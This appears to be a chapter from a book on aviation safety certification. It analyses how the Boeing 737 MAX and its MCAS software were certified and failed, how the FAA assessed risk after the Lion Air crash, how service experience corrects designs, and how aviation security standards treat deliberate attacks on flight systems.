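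Rushby suggested using formal methods to check the requirements themselves, because software tools can examine far more combinations of events than a reviewer can. He also suggested adding a simple monitor to check the system's outputs against safety requirements during flight. If the spoilers rose in the air, for instance, the monitor could signal the other systems to ignore the command. The monitor would help even if the spoiler program's detailed requirements were wrong, provided someone had thought to require that the spoilers stay down in flight.

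## How the Boeing 737 MAX was certified with MCAS

On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The FAA had approved the design in March 2017, after Boeing classified this failure as far less serious than it turned out to be.

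### What MCAS did

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift.

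Boeing changed the 737 MAX's aerodynamics and added MCAS. Without these changes, the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling requirements, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators.

MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels on the back of the stabilizer. They also trim the airplane by adjusting the stabilizer itself, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second to lower the nose. When the angle fell, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

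Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the angle still appeared too high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would keep lowering the nose whatever the aircraft's actual angle. If each activation tilted the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees and the pilots reversed only 2 degrees of it, the stabilizer would be 2 degrees out of position after four activations. To stop this, the crew had to disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

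### The two accidents

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and MCAS lowered the nose several times. An extra pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain reported several alerts in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

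A different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next day as Lion Air Flight 610. According to flight data in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), the stick shaker activated at take-off and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The crew corrected this, and MCAS acted again. After the crew briefly extended the flaps and then retracted them, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully correct the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A rescue diver also died during the recovery.

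The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots to turn the cutout switches off in such an event and leave them off. After estimating the risk of another accident, it let the rest of the fleet keep flying.

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS lowered the nose twice, and the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down after the captain's corrections. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them, but they still had to pull on the column to stay level. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the trim wheel becomes harder to turn by hand as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim.

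About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim commands, which suggests the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States three days later.

### Why Boeing called the failure "major"

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classified this, in normal flight, as a major failure condition, which the rules allow up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The ban on single failures doesn't apply to major conditions, so Boeing could make MCAS depend on one sensor.

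Boeing told the NTSB that it chose this class because a crew would easily notice the unwanted movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column. Boeing said the crew could then level the aircraft with the column alone or with the trim switches, and would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker and the warnings about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews therefore had to pick out the stabilizer problem from among several, which the simulator pilots did not have to do. Boeing's engineering simulator also didn't reproduce the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand.

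The classification also assumed that crews would be extremely reliable. If the failure could occur once in 100,000 hours and would destroy the aircraft unless the crew responded correctly, crews could fail only about once in 10,000 such events for the aircraft to stay within the catastrophic limit:

10<sup>-5</sup> activations per hour × 10<sup>-4</sup> chance that the crew fails = 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour

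Three crews faced the failure on the Lion Air and Ethiopian aircraft, and only the crew with an extra pilot survived. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but they make a rate of one in 10,000 very hard to believe.

Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation as hazardous in a wider range of flight conditions that aircraft rarely enter, which set a limit of 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. To meet this limit, it factored in a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, which allowed MCAS to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and that using it in a safety assessment was not standard practice. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the failure and the flight conditions are independent, although unintended nose-down movement could itself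 push an aircraft out of normal flight.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the problem and three to react. In that time MCAS would move the stabilizer by about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance on how long test pilots should wait before correcting a failure that they, unlike airline pilots on ordinary flights, know is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and found no studies to support either number. FAA studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than the times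 in the guidance, even for events they expected. But applicants had to justify their recognition time only if they assumed less than one second.

In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing never told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about this. The test showed that the severity of the failure depended on how quickly the pilot responded, though one slow response doesn't show how often pilots would be slow.

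Boeing used the same short reaction time for another requirement, to show that the aircraft remained controllable when out of trim. It allowed for three seconds of stabilizer movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in total. That rate was the speed of the pilots' electric trim, and MCAS was faster. On the accident flights, single MCAS activations lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough at the MCAS rate to move the stabilizer about four times as far.

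### The stronger version

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft's handling near a stall was also unacceptable at low speed, and in March 2016 it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the largest movement in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

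| | Original version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | High speed | High and low speed |
| Largest movement in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to complete it at 0.27 degrees per second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Movement before a pilot responds after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |

The original version would have stopped by itself before the pilot was assumed to react. With the extended version, only the pilot's response kept the movement to about one degree, so the four-second assumption became much more important.

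Boeing did not update its system safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of the MCAS requirements after Revision C, the last to cover only high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

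The NTSB reported, somewhat differently, that pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator and Boeing decided that the hazard class was still correct. Both accounts may be true, if Boeing ran the simulator tests without revising the assessment. The tests would have been weak evidence anyway, because they left out the other alerts.

Boeing also concluded that several unintended MCAS activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. On both accident flights, the crews only partly corrected some of the stabilizer movements, so the aircraft was still out of trim when MCAS activated again.

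Another Boeing analysis examined how failures could combine across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing already considered this catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from one sensor much more dangerous. Two independent sensors, like the two computers described earlier, would hardly ever both fail in the same hour, but MCAS relied on only one.

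### What Boeing told the FAA and pilots

The House committee found that in 2013 Boeing had deliberately avoided defining MCAS as a new function, because that would have meant higher costs, more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing's engineers told the Joint Authorities Technical Review that they did not see MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had it. The reviewers disagreed because the two versions differed in important ways, and because MCAS on the 737 MAX moved the stabilizer to change how the column felt to the pilot, a use that the regulations were not written for.

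Boeing described MCAS in pieces across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the older 737. It did not update its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Boeing kept important assumptions in internal papers.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The reviewers believed that if the staff had known these details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the panels that pilots move with the column.

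On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers on Boeing's 737 MAX programme approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual. The FAA agreed, according to the House committee. The FAA group that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of what MCAS did, so it could not judge whether pilots should learn about it. The aircraft was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the House committee found that the alert did not work on many 737 MAX aircraft.

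### The checkers inside Boeing

At first, the FAA let Boeing's ODA unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and it delegated more as the work went on. It had intended to review the MCAS safety documents itself but later delegated that review to the unit as well. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five Boeing aircraft programmes.

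The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered delegation common practice among regulators and thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough oversight. On the 737 MAX, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the people in the unit, who had to try to solve problems internally before taking them to FAA specialists.

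In 2015 and 2016, Boeing engineers and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, false readings and repeated activation. According to the House committee, some colleagues dismissed these concerns and Boeing did not investigate them thoroughly enough. Nobody told the FAA about them, because no rule specifically required it.

Keeping more decisions inside the FAA might not have been enough. The House committee reported that FAA managers overruled 18 of the agency's own officials on a separate question about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cable if an engine broke apart. In 2019, the FAA office supervising Boeing rejected the removal of copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision a week later. Boeing had already removed the foil from about 40 sets of wings,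 and an FAA official told the committee's staff that this put managers under pressure to approve the change.

### An amendment to a 1967 certificate

The FAA certified the 737 MAX by amending the type certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967, rather than issuing a new one. When a manufacturer changes an existing design, it has to show compliance with the rules only for the changed parts and any areas affected by the change.

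The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also require applicants to examine "areas affecting a change". It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rule, and that FAA staff had no doubt that the 737 MAX qualified for an amendment.

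Boeing also obtained exceptions from parts of the current rule on cockpit alerts. It expected pilots to have experience on the older 737 and argued that differences in the new aircraft would confuse them. Yet some airlines bought the 737 MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of Flight 302 had started directly on the MAX. FAA staff asked whether many small differences might together require more training. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require anyone to consider their combined effect, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016.

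### Did the software meet its requirements?

Bloomfield and Rushby argued that the 737 MAX accidents came from flawed requirements, not from a failure to implement them. The flight data mostly support this. When the sensor reported a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine or ten seconds. After the pilots used their trim switches, it waited five seconds and acted again, as Boeing had designed it to do. The reviewers and the NTSB did not identify a programming error in this behavior. More thorough coverage testing would have confirmed that the software met its requirements.

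But the House committee concluded that, in the crashes, MCAS violated two of Boeing's own general requirements: that it have no "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft, and that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. The program met its detailed requirements, but those requirements did not satisfy the general ones.

To discover this, Boeing would have had to test the whole aircraft with a faulty sensor and a crew that did not expect the fault. Boeing's records made the problem harder to notice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing kept its assumptions separate from its requirements and had no obvious way of checking that the assumptions stayed valid as the design changed.

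The error began with how Boeing classified the hazard of unintended MCAS activation. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. Better communication might have led someone to question the classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design.

### Where the investigators differ

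Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) gave the widest range of causes for the crash of Lion Air Flight 610. Its final report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), including design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (AP, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). But the committee's chairman told reporters that everything pointed back to the manufacturer and to how MCAS had been approved, according to The Phnom Penh Post.

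The NTSB focused on Boeing's assumptions about pilots and chose not to analyse the accident crews' actions. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, put more blame on Boeing's management and on the FAA, which it considered too close to the company. It rejected the idea that inexperience explained the crashes, pointing out that both captains had flown more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Its account of Flight 302 relied on the interim report by Ethiopia's investigators, who found that the aircraft had no known technical problems before the flight and that a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times.

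The crews' actions matter to the accident investigations, but they are a poor defence of the certification. The Lion Air crew that landed safely showed that pilots could survive the failure, but Boeing's classification required nearly all crews to survive it, including those with less training. Boeing sold the aircraft worldwide, and other countries had no equivalent to the American rule that generally required co-pilots to have at least 1,500 hours of experience.

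The investigators also disagreed about whether the aircraft complied with the rules. The House committee noted that Boeing and the FAA had both suggested it did, and concluded that a system in which a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months was fundamentally flawed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure, and asked the FAA to check the 737 MAX again against rules on stall tests, the flight manual and the automatic flight controls. It also suspected that MCAS and related functions amounted to a system for identifying stalls. If they did, a design that let a single failure trigger the system would not have met the FAA's guidance.

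### A bad model or a model not followed

There is a good case that Boeing did not follow the model. Its own instructions told designers to remove hazards, or protect against them in the design, before relying on pilots, but for MCAS it relied on pilots first. It left out fail-safe techniques described in the FAA's guidance, such as comparing signals or limiting how far a system can move a control surface. Boeing had also chosen to meet ARP4754A, the edition of the development standard then in force, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found many instances in which its process fell short. Its safety assessment covered only an outdated version of MCAS, which would fail under almost any set of rules.

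But the rules and guidance also allowed some of the most important mistakes. FAA guidance told applicants to assume that pilots would immediately correct heavy control forces. The rule for changed aircraft let Boeing leave the sensors out of its review. In 2001, an advisory group recommended updating the main safety rule and its guidance, but the FAA had not done so when Boeing applied in 2012. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that an aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe, because regulators cannot anticipate how every complex system will interact with others.

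Following the existing certification process carefully would probably have prevented both accidents, since one realistic simulator test with a false sensor reading could have shown that the hazard classification was wrong. The process is still fragile, because one untested assumption about pilots was enough to remove several protections at once, and no later step required anyone to test it.

### The redesign and the new rules

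Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors. In September 2019, the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress that the system would not operate if the readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, as Air101 (2019) reported. They differed by about 20 degrees on Lion Air Flight 610 and 59 degrees on Ethiopian Flight 302, so the new version would not have activated on either flight. MCAS also acts only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. Boeing limited how far it can move the stabilizer so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

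These changes addressed the single sensor and the repeated commands, the first two safety issues listed in the FAA (2021) review of the aircraft. The FAA also set up a panel of independent experts to evaluate the redesign. The panel's conclusions appeared in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator before they flew the aircraft again.

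An unintended activation now requires two sensors to be wrong in nearly the same way. This is much less likely than one sensor being wrong if the sensors fail independently, but the same maintenance mistake on both could still cause matching errors. The new design will also switch MCAS off more often, because one bad sensor can disable it. Boeing had classified the loss of MCAS as minor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that this classification ensured enough reliability, since the aircraft needed MCAS to meet handling requirements. However, the review saw nothing unsafe in a short simulator session without MCAS.

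In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which includes the limits on delegation described earlier. Section 115 also led to a change in the FAA's guidance on system safety. AC 25.1309-1B, which replaced the 1988 circular in August 2024, puts more emphasis on clearly documenting technical details, failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them. Under this guidance, people reviewing a safety assessment should be able to see an assumption like Boeing's four seconds and ask for evidence.

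The circular does not specify how long a pilot needs to respond, and it still leaves the assessment of the crew's response to expert judgment. In 2019, the NTSB had asked for more. It wanted manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure could set off, and the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots and require their use.

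## How experience in service corrects a certified design

Once an aircraft enters service, parts fail in ways engineers did not expect, crews meet situations nobody analysed, and some of the assumptions behind its type certificate turn out to be wrong. Regulators collect evidence of these problems and can order airlines to change the aircraft or the way they fly it.

### From a report to an order

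American rules require manufacturers to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA. The agency also shares data with the industry through a programme that draws on 104 sources, including accident records, flight recorder data and voluntary reports from crews. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered a review of the FAA's risk analysis. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) noted that the programme has no worldwide operational data and that the FAA can wait months for data it requests. The lack of worldwide data is a serious gap for aircraft sold around the world, such as the 737 MAX, which first crashed in Indonesia.

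FAA engineers screen the reports and quickly judge how urgent each problem is. If a problem is urgent, the FAA acts first and does the full analysis later. Otherwise the engineers calculate the risk, and a review board decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify an aircraft or to change its procedures. For less urgent problems, the FAA publishes a proposal and invites comments before it issues the directive.

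Only the head of the FAA can ground a fleet. The guidance doesn't give engineers a risk figure that triggers a grounding, and the National Academies thought it shouldn't. But according to HSToday, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general asked the FAA to document how it makes such decisions, and the FAA agreed.

After a crash, a body separate from the regulator usually investigates. In the United States this is the NTSB, which can issue recommendations but cannot order changes. It can issue them before a final report, as it did in 2019, when it used the preliminary reports of the two 737 MAX accidents to make recommendations about pilots' reactions.

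A safety management system is supposed to catch problems earlier by requiring a company to look for hazards, assess the risks and check that its remedies work. The FAA has required airlines to have one since 2015. *Safety Management Systems* (FAA, 2024) extended the requirement to charter and air-tour operators and to companies that both design and build aircraft, and gave existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply. Employees must have a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal, which might have helped the Boeing engineers who worried about MCAS's single sensor.

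The evidence for safety management systems is thin. The FAA looked at 248 accidents among charter and air-tour operators from 2015 to 2019 and judged in hindsight that a safety management system could have mitigated 39 of them. It estimated that the rule requiring these systems would cost $47.4 million a year but did not quantify the benefits.

### The risk analysis of December 2018

The FAA issued its emergency directive about the cutout switches on 7 November 2018, nine days after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed. The directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal.

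On 3 December, the FAA completed a calculation using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The method multiplies three quantities:

expected fatal accidents = number of times the problem will occur × chance that it causes an accident × severity

Severity is the number of deaths divided by the number of people on board. The FAA used 1.05, which means that everyone on board dies, along with five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft.

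The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* gives the FAA's other main assumptions: an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a lifetime of about 30 years, and one crew in 100 failing to react properly to a false MCAS activation. The FAA assumed the other 99 would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

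The FAA predicted 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix MCAS, or about one accident every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gave the fleet's lifetime as 45 years, which would make it one every three years. The figure of 15.4 implies that the FAA expected roughly 1,500 false activations. The FAA's guideline for corrective action is 0.02 fatal accidents over a fleet's remaining life, so the prediction was 770 times the guideline.

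The estimated share of crews that fail matters most and is the least certain figure. If one crew in ten failed, the same calculation would give 154 accidents. In The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, former FAA engineer Robert Jones described choosing such a figure for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got hugely varying answers and settled on 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The National Academies found that the FAA's guidance compares a single estimate with the threshold without accounting for the estimate's uncertainty.

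The FAA was now assuming that 1 in 100 crews would not cope with the MCAS failure even after receiving a warning. Boeing had classified the failure as major, which was safe only if no more than about 1 crew in 10,000 failed to cope, so the assumed rate was about 100 times too high to support the certification. Two weeks later, Boeing reviewed its work on MCAS for the FAA. It listed several gaps, including that it had not analysed false readings from one sensor, but concluded that none of them broke the rules. An FAA draft review in early 2019 also found no violations. Both reviews examined whether Boeing had complied, and neither led the FAA to reclassify the failure.

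### Why the fleet kept flying

The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, later said the analysis was meant to help determine how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and relied on the directive until then. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, confirmed to the House committee's staff that the agency had decided the changes could wait.

The risk over those months can be estimated roughly. If the 15.4 accidents are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, there is one for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. If an average of 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until July, the chance of another accident was about 1 in 40. At 190 deaths per accident, the expected number of deaths was nearly five. The FAA's guideline allows at most three while a fix is under way. Assuming a 45-year lifetime instead lowers the expected deaths to just over three,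 so the plan was at best close to the limit, even with an optimistic assumption about crews.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed 14 weeks after the FAA finished its analysis. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another accident that soon was about 1 in 100. By December 2018, though, two crews were known to have faced the failure, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews facing the failure crashed, the chance of another accident within 14 weeks was more than 1 in 3.

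The FAA completed another analysis on 12 March 2019 and grounded the 737 Max the next day, after many other countries had already grounded it. The inspector general found that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it did the analysis. He later wrote to the committee that after the accident the agency knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about the forecast of 15 accidents, and it declined to discuss the analysis with the National Academies. The Academies learned that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

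### The Airbus A320 in 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its crew. The pilots diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus suspected a fault in one of the computers that move the control surfaces. On 28 November, it announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need.

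EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. It warned that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The fault affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, and airlines had to fix each one before it carried passengers again. On most, mechanics reloaded an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Several hundred older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus said that by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed a fix.

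EASA acted when the computer was only a possible cause and nobody had died. Its decision was also easier than the FAA's in 2018, because airlines could go back to an earlier program with a good record. The 737 MAX had no earlier version of MCAS that was safe to return to, so the FAA would have had to ground the fleet for months.

The FAA acted faster in January 2024, after a panel blew out of the fuselage of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX because of a problem in how Boeing had built the aircraft. The agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day and, according to FAA (2024), required a thorough inspection of each before it returned to service. It also refused to let Boeing increase 737 MAX production.

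### Does the safety record support the targets?

The FAA cites the service record to defend its probability values, but it credits those values only together with fail-safe design and qualitative guidance. This is a more careful claim than saying that the one-in-a-billion figure works alone.

Accidents have become rarer. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a reprinted Dow Jones story, put the worldwide rate in 2018 at about one per 3 million flights, or one per 7.5 million hours if an average flight lasts 2.5 hours. The British estimate from the 1960s was one severe accident per million hours, so the rate has fallen about sevenfold, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of accidents.

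Very little of that improvement can come from making system failures rarer. The British attributed only about 10% of severe accidents to aircraft systems, so even perfect systems would have cut the rate by only about a tenth. Better training, air traffic control, maintenance and engines must account for much of the rest. New systems helped too, especially those that warn pilots about terrain, but the probability targets only limit how often a system may fail and don't require anyone to install it.

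The targets allow far more accidents than actually happen. An aircraft with 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophe from its systems about once in 10 million hours. The FAA's handbook puts a passenger's average risk of death on American airliners, from all causes, at around one in 100 million per flight hour. Real aircraft must therefore have either far fewer catastrophic conditions or systems that fail much less often than the targets allow. But this record can't show that engineers would have built less safe aircraft with a looser target of 10<sup>-8</sup>.

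The 737 MAX allows a rare comparison in which the other factors are roughly constant, because it and the previous 737 flew in the same years, under the same air traffic control and often with the same pilots. Boeing's calculations for the MAX had met the certification limits, but when the FAA grounded it, it had suffered about two catastrophic accidents per million flights, against one per 10 million for the previous 737. If the MAX had been as safe as the older aircraft, the chance of two accidents in its first million flights would have been about 1 in 200.

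Accident rates also reflect corrections made after approval. The 787 now flies with its batteries in steel boxes, and the 737 MAX now compares readings from two sensors. The accident record is therefore good evidence for approval and correction working together, but weak evidence for the probability targets alone.

### What learning from service requires

Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours will show up about 30 times a year, and one that occurs once in 10 million hours will show up about every three years. A fault at the catastrophic limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour would show up less than once in 300 years. Service experience can therefore correct a design whose failure rate is much higher than estimated at certification, as the 787 battery's was. It works this well because the aircraft are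 nearly identical, so a failure on one is evidence about all the others.

Someone also has to notice the failure and report it. The Lion Air crew that survived a false MCAS activation did not mention the cutout switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew took off without knowing how the first had kept control of the aircraft. Latent failures are even harder to catch, because there may be nothing to report until a second failure occurs. Crashes, by contrast, are hard to hide, and flight recorders usually preserve the data needed to explain them.

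Failures that kill no one are the least harmful way to learn what is wrong with a design. The JetBlue flight landed in Tampa, and the first 787 battery fire happened on a parked aircraft. Fail-safe design makes such warnings more common because, when a backup takes over, a failure that could have caused an accident leads to a report instead. MCAS relied on one sensor, so the crew was the only backup.

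Finally, the design has to change slowly enough for experience to build up. Decades of service on the older 737 provided no evidence about MCAS, and the record of 14,000 industrial cells did not reliably predict how the 787's battery would perform. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft received new flight-control software every month, each version would fly only about 250,000 hours. A month without failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the new version fails less than once in about 80,000 hours.

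## How aviation deals with deliberate attack

Manufacturers can correct a design in service because faults appear occasionally and people report them. An attacker who finds a fault can keep it secret until they want to use it. Aviation regulators therefore handle deliberate attack in a separate process, which has its own standards and no probability target.

### Why a failure rate does not describe an attacker

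A program's failure rate in ordinary use depends on which inputs make it fail and how often those inputs arrive:

probability of failure per input = sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the program fails

Someone who wants the program to fail can search for a failing input and deliver it, instead of waiting for one to arrive. An input chosen to make a system fail is called an adversarial input.

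Suppose the flight computers on an airliner read about 100 messages from the ground per flight hour, and a software fault makes them stop on one message in 10<sup>12</sup>. Ordinary traffic would trigger the fault once in 10 billion flight hours, a tenth of the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier would have about a 0.6% chance of ever experiencing the fault.

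Suppose someone finds the message and can send it to an aircraft. The probability that a computer stops rises from 10<sup>-12</sup> per message to nearly 1. Three computers don't help if they run the same program and read the same message, because they all stop together. The message also works on every other aircraft with that software, so the attacker has to find it only once.

If a single message triggers the fault regardless of what came before it, a computer that tries a million random messages a second will find that message in about 12 days on average. An attacker with a copy of the program can study the code and may need less time. The manufacturer can run the same search first, so deliberate searching is more useful against attackers than thousands of hours of testing with typical inputs. But the manufacturer has to find every such fault, because an attacker needs only one.

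Giving each computer a different program makes the attack harder, because one message may no longer stop them all. But it doesn't justify multiplying the programs' failure rates, because an attacker who has found a fault in each program can exploit all the faults at about the same time. Common cause analysis would therefore have to treat the attacker as a shared cause of the failures.

Nobody has the records needed to estimate how often someone will try to attack flight controls. In principle, engineers could multiply the chance of an attempt in a given hour by the chance that it works. Insurers do something similar for burglary, but they have records of many burglars and many houses. The chance of an attempt on flight controls also changes with politics, the price of equipment and what researchers publish. Incident numbers fluctuate even in the wider aviation sector, where attacks are common.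 According to Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*, organisations reported 290 cyber incidents to the US government in 2020, 562 in 2022, 151 in 2024 and 352 in 2025. These figures don't measure successful intrusions into flight systems, for which no rate exists.

### The security process

The Boeing 787 connected aircraft systems to outside networks much more than earlier airliners did. During the plane's development, the FAA concluded that its existing rules, including section 25.1309, were inadequate for the resulting security risks. The main safety circular still gives little help with security. The regulations that the FAA lists as related to it cover subjects from fuselage doors to emergency lighting, but none is about security.

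RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, jointly developed standards to fill the gap. DO-326A, published in Europe as ED-202A, describes the security process that runs alongside an aircraft's development. DO-356A, or ED-203A, gives methods for carrying out that process, and DO-355A, or ED-204A, covers security after delivery.

The process covers intentional unauthorized electronic interaction, including malware and data tampering. It excludes physical attacks, such as cutting a bundle of wires or contaminating the fuel, which other agencies handle. Other agencies also handle the theft of passengers' credit card details, unless the same weakness could affect the safety of the aircraft.

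Engineers first list the systems that need protection, whom they trust, and every route into those systems, such as maintenance laptops, airport networks, satellite links and USB devices. They then identify threat conditions, which are like failure conditions but result from someone's interference. Both kinds of condition use the same five severity classes.

For example, mechanics may use a laptop to load new software into the flight control computers. If an attacker infected the laptop, it could load altered software that makes the aircraft uncontrollable, so the threat condition is catastrophic. Engineers trace each step from the infection to the loss of control and judge how much knowledge, equipment, access and time an attacker would need. They then rate the level of threat with a word such as "high" or "low". The worse the threat condition, the lower the level of threat must be for the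 risk to be acceptable.

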